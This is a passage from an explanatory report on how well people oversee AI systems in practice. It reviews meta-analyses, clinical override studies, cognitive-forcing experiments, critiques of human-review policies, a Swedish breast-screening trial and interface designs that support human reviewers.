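| Creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
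| Person better than the model alone | +0.46 |
| Model better than the person alone | −0.54 |

One group of researchers tested the same kind of interface on two tasks, each with a model that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. On detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, which was worse than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

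At 69%, a hotel site does 14 percentage points better than it would with people alone, but four points worse than with the model alone.

The loss may have been smaller in the later experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022–23. But a loss also appears in research on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 measured effects. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to g = −0.20.

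Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether the person added anything to the model.

Human-AI combinations did better in the 2026 analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. The 2026 result doesn't prove that dividing the work causes the improvement, because tasks that are easy to divide may differ from others in other ways that help combinations succeed.

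### When doctors overrule the model

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what has to happen for a combination to beat both the person and the model. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question, sees the model's answer and then decides. If the doctor never changes an answer that the model agrees with, only disagreements matter:

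gain over the model alone = share of cases where the doctor rightly rejects its answer − share where the doctor wrongly rejects it

gain over the doctor alone = share of cases where the doctor rightly switches to the model's answer − share where the doctor wrongly switches

A person and a model together do better than either alone only if each corrects more of the other's mistakes than it adds. For example, if a doctor rejects the model's answer in 50 of 1,000 cases, and is right in 30 of them and wrong in 20, the two together get ten more cases right than the model alone.

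Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Changed a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
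| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

Clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone for ulcerative colitis, colorectal lesions and spinal X-rays, the three tasks where unaided clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which people become reluctant to correct a strong AI and rely on it too much.

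Their counts suggest instead that the main problem was too little reliance on the AI. In the four failures, clinicians who started with the right diagnosis usually kept it, but those who started with the wrong one mostly ignored the AI's correct answer. In the knee study, radiologists stuck to a wrong diagnosis 238 times despite correct advice and gave up a right one only 21 times because of wrong advice.

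In other experiments, people have relied far too much on AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

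The contrast may arise partly because doctors in the seven clinical studies committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. This seems to have made them more likely to keep their wrong diagnoses as well as their right ones. A hospital that makes doctors answer first should therefore also check how often they reject good advice.

The form of the advice can matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI and when a biased AI gave only a descriptive flag. When the AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. A flag leaves people to decide what to do, but they might also pay less attention to a correct flag.

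### What explanations and forced pauses do

Explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Explanations helped when the task was hard to do without them, but less so when they were difficult to understand. People also relied less on wrong outputs when they could earn a bonus for doing the task properly.

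*AI Watchdog* (2026) similarly reports that, in five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. In the benefits office, a link from the income estimate to the overdue wages on the payslip would meet this condition. A paragraph about how the model weighs a dozen factors would not, because the officer would still have to calculate the income to check the estimate.

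Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an output. For instance, they may have to wait for the AI's suggestion or give their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

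| Result | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them catch more of the AI's mistakes but barely changed their overall score. On the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. The figures imply that they found the right ingredient in roughly 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who only had explanations. Being forced to think seems to have made them miss some correct answers too.

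People who trusted a design more, or liked it more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Designs meant to make reviewers think don't always work, so a designer can't assume that reviewers will use a pause to think. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

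### People who approve or override

Laws often rely on an official who can reject an algorithm's output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research shows they can't do so reliably.

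Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in detention. Judges also tended to make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Letting officials override a biased system can therefore introduce further bias.

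The police results are easier to interpret because someone can establish whether a face match was correct. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a higher detention rate doesn't by itself show that the judges' predictions were worse. The different treatment of defendants with the same score is stronger evidence of a problem.

Green's second objection is that a required human review can make a faulty system look safe. An agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, and front-line staff may get the blame when it fails.

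The poor record of overrides has exceptions. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Results were also mixed in the seven clinical studies. When clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right in 39% to 49% of cases in the four studies where the combination failed, but in 59% to 83% in the other three. An agency therefore needs to measure how well its own staff override the model.

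*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to such criticism by asking what makes oversight effective. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise its four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does or the effects it has.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response.
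- Self-control: the person can act on their own judgement, and isn't too tired to do so.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

These conditions help an office find out why its reviews fail, but they don't say how many errors a reviewer should catch.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and show that any planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that case. This proposal fits well with the four conditions, since an agency could test each of them in a trial. But officers who do well in a two-week trial may pay less attention after a year, so the office would also need regular audits.

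### People who supervise agents

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) points out that most studies of oversight concern experts. But people who use an agent at home or at work have to supervise it without special training. Showing them the agent's plan before it acts helps only if they notice when the plan is wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people questions makes them check an AI's work more carefully. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

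According to the paper, questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the difference was statistically significant only against the what-if questions, not against asking no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although those who answered them missed errors most often.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the conclusion. In it, people who answered questions about assumptions were less likely to judge the work correctly than people who answered none. It also showed more correct judgements on the tasks with errors, whereas the unadjusted results show fewer. Both contradictions would disappear if wrong judgements had accidentally been counted as correct in the second analysis. The questions about assumptions would then have helped, but the paper doesn't resolve the contradictions.

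Participants spent only about an hour on the experiment, and three of the five plans or drafts they saw contained errors. Someone who uses a reliable agent every day may see one bad plan in 50. If that person stops reading the plans, they may not notice any harm for weeks.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Gommers and colleagues reported the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the mammograms without AI. False alarms did not increase.

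The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. Interim results showed that this procedure reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Several features of screening suited this division of work. Most women who attend don't have cancer, so a second reading of every mammogram takes a lot of time and rarely changes the result. The radiologist can examine the same image as the AI. One radiologist still read each mammogram that the AI gave a low score, but in the benefits office nobody would see the 800 claims that the model decided by itself.

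Screening programmes can also discover some of their mistakes later, when a woman develops symptoms before her next appointment. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening. The arrangement with AI found more cancers, but the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the risk scores, the marked areas or the radiologists' own judgement. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how often radiologists corrected the AI or whether they improved its results.

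### What an interface can repair

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops in 2025 in which 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience oversaw an AI that had graded students' tests. They worked in groups of three and had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but soon found this inefficient and frustrating.

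Participants then looked for ways to check fewer answers. Some chose unusual answers or those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to make more mistakes. Others looked for students who might fail because of an error. Some preferred answers that were easy or fun to check, which is a poor way to find mistakes.

From the discussions, Faas and colleagues identified four needs. Overseers want to understand their role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues or with the AI itself. The researchers combined these needs with a theory of what makes work satisfying to produce twelve design considerations:

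| Quality of the work | Consideration | Example for the grading system |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | Offer a mix of exercises and kinds of mistake |
| Stimulating | Meaningful contribution | Show students who are close to failing in a separate area |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI | Show how certain the AI is about each type of exercise |
| Mastery | Understanding the role | Leave out the "accept" button for individual grades |
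| Mastery | Feedback | Show how a correction changes the overall results |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to work | Let people save tests for later |
| Autonomous | Choice of method | Let people sort and group tests |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues | Let people share interesting answers |
| Relational | Connection with those affected | Let people add encouraging comments for students |
| Relational | Relationship with the AI | Let people discuss grades with it |
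| Tolerable | Manageable workload | Summarise the results for each exercise |
| Tolerable | Clear division of tasks | Let people ask the AI to grade again instead of doing it themselves |

Participants left out an "accept" button because they feared it would draw them back into grading every test instead of overseeing the system. Discussions with the AI could also bias people in its favour, because it would be behaving like a colleague. Participants made their interfaces out of paper, and nobody tested whether the designs helped people find more errors.

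In the three-month study of statistics tutors, Faas and colleagues put several of these ideas into practice. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. After six weeks, they described the work as repetitive and didn't know what they were supposed to achieve. The researchers introduced six changes in week nine:

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations, for example by length | Seven tutors valued the control, though the work remained repetitive |
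| Peer sharing | Let tutors discuss conversations on a shared page | Created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their reviews | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors return to a conversation | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to get advice from others |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student | Allowed more direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |
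| Change to the assistant | Used tutors' earlier feedback to revise its instructions | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but happened only once |

In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. All but one reported the same or a weaker sense of connection with other people, even though they had praised peer sharing in discussion. Faas and colleagues suggest that the sharing feature may have made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked. With so few tutors and only about three weeks of use, these results are tentative.

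One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The interface could help tutors compare their judgements, but improving it couldn't settle what counted as a mistake. The people responsible for the course still had to decide how the assistant should behave.

Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made the task more rewarding. Faas and colleagues warn that this could also make tutors less able to judge the assistant independently.

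The study examined what the work was like and didn't measure how many mistakes the tutors found. Motivated tutors may check more carefully, but the conversations they find interesting aren't necessarily the ones with mistakes. A course could let tutors choose some conversations and assign others at random. It could also include a few with known mistakes and count how many of those mistakes the tutors catch.
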